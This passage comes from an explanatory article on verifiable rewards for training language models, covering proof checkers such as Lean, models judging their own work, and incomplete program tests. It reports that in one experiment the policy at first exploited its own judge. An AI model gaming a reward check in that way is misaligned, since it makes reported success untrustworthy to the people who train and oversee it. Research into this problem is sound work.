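He and colleagues expect such checks to scale better than votes because their reliability doesn't depend on the policy. Finding a proof may take years, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify it in seconds. The researchers also count a model's checking of its own work as an outside reward if checking is much easier than solving. In one experiment, models wrote expressions that combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether those expressions reached it. The policy at first exploited this judge, but reward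 accuracy recovered and the models kept improving. The models still generated their own labels, however, and the smaller untuned model succeeded with only one of the two sets of judging instructions they tried.

A fixed check can also be incomplete, as the two simple program tests were in the study by Wen and colleagues. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure this statement expresses the intended problem.
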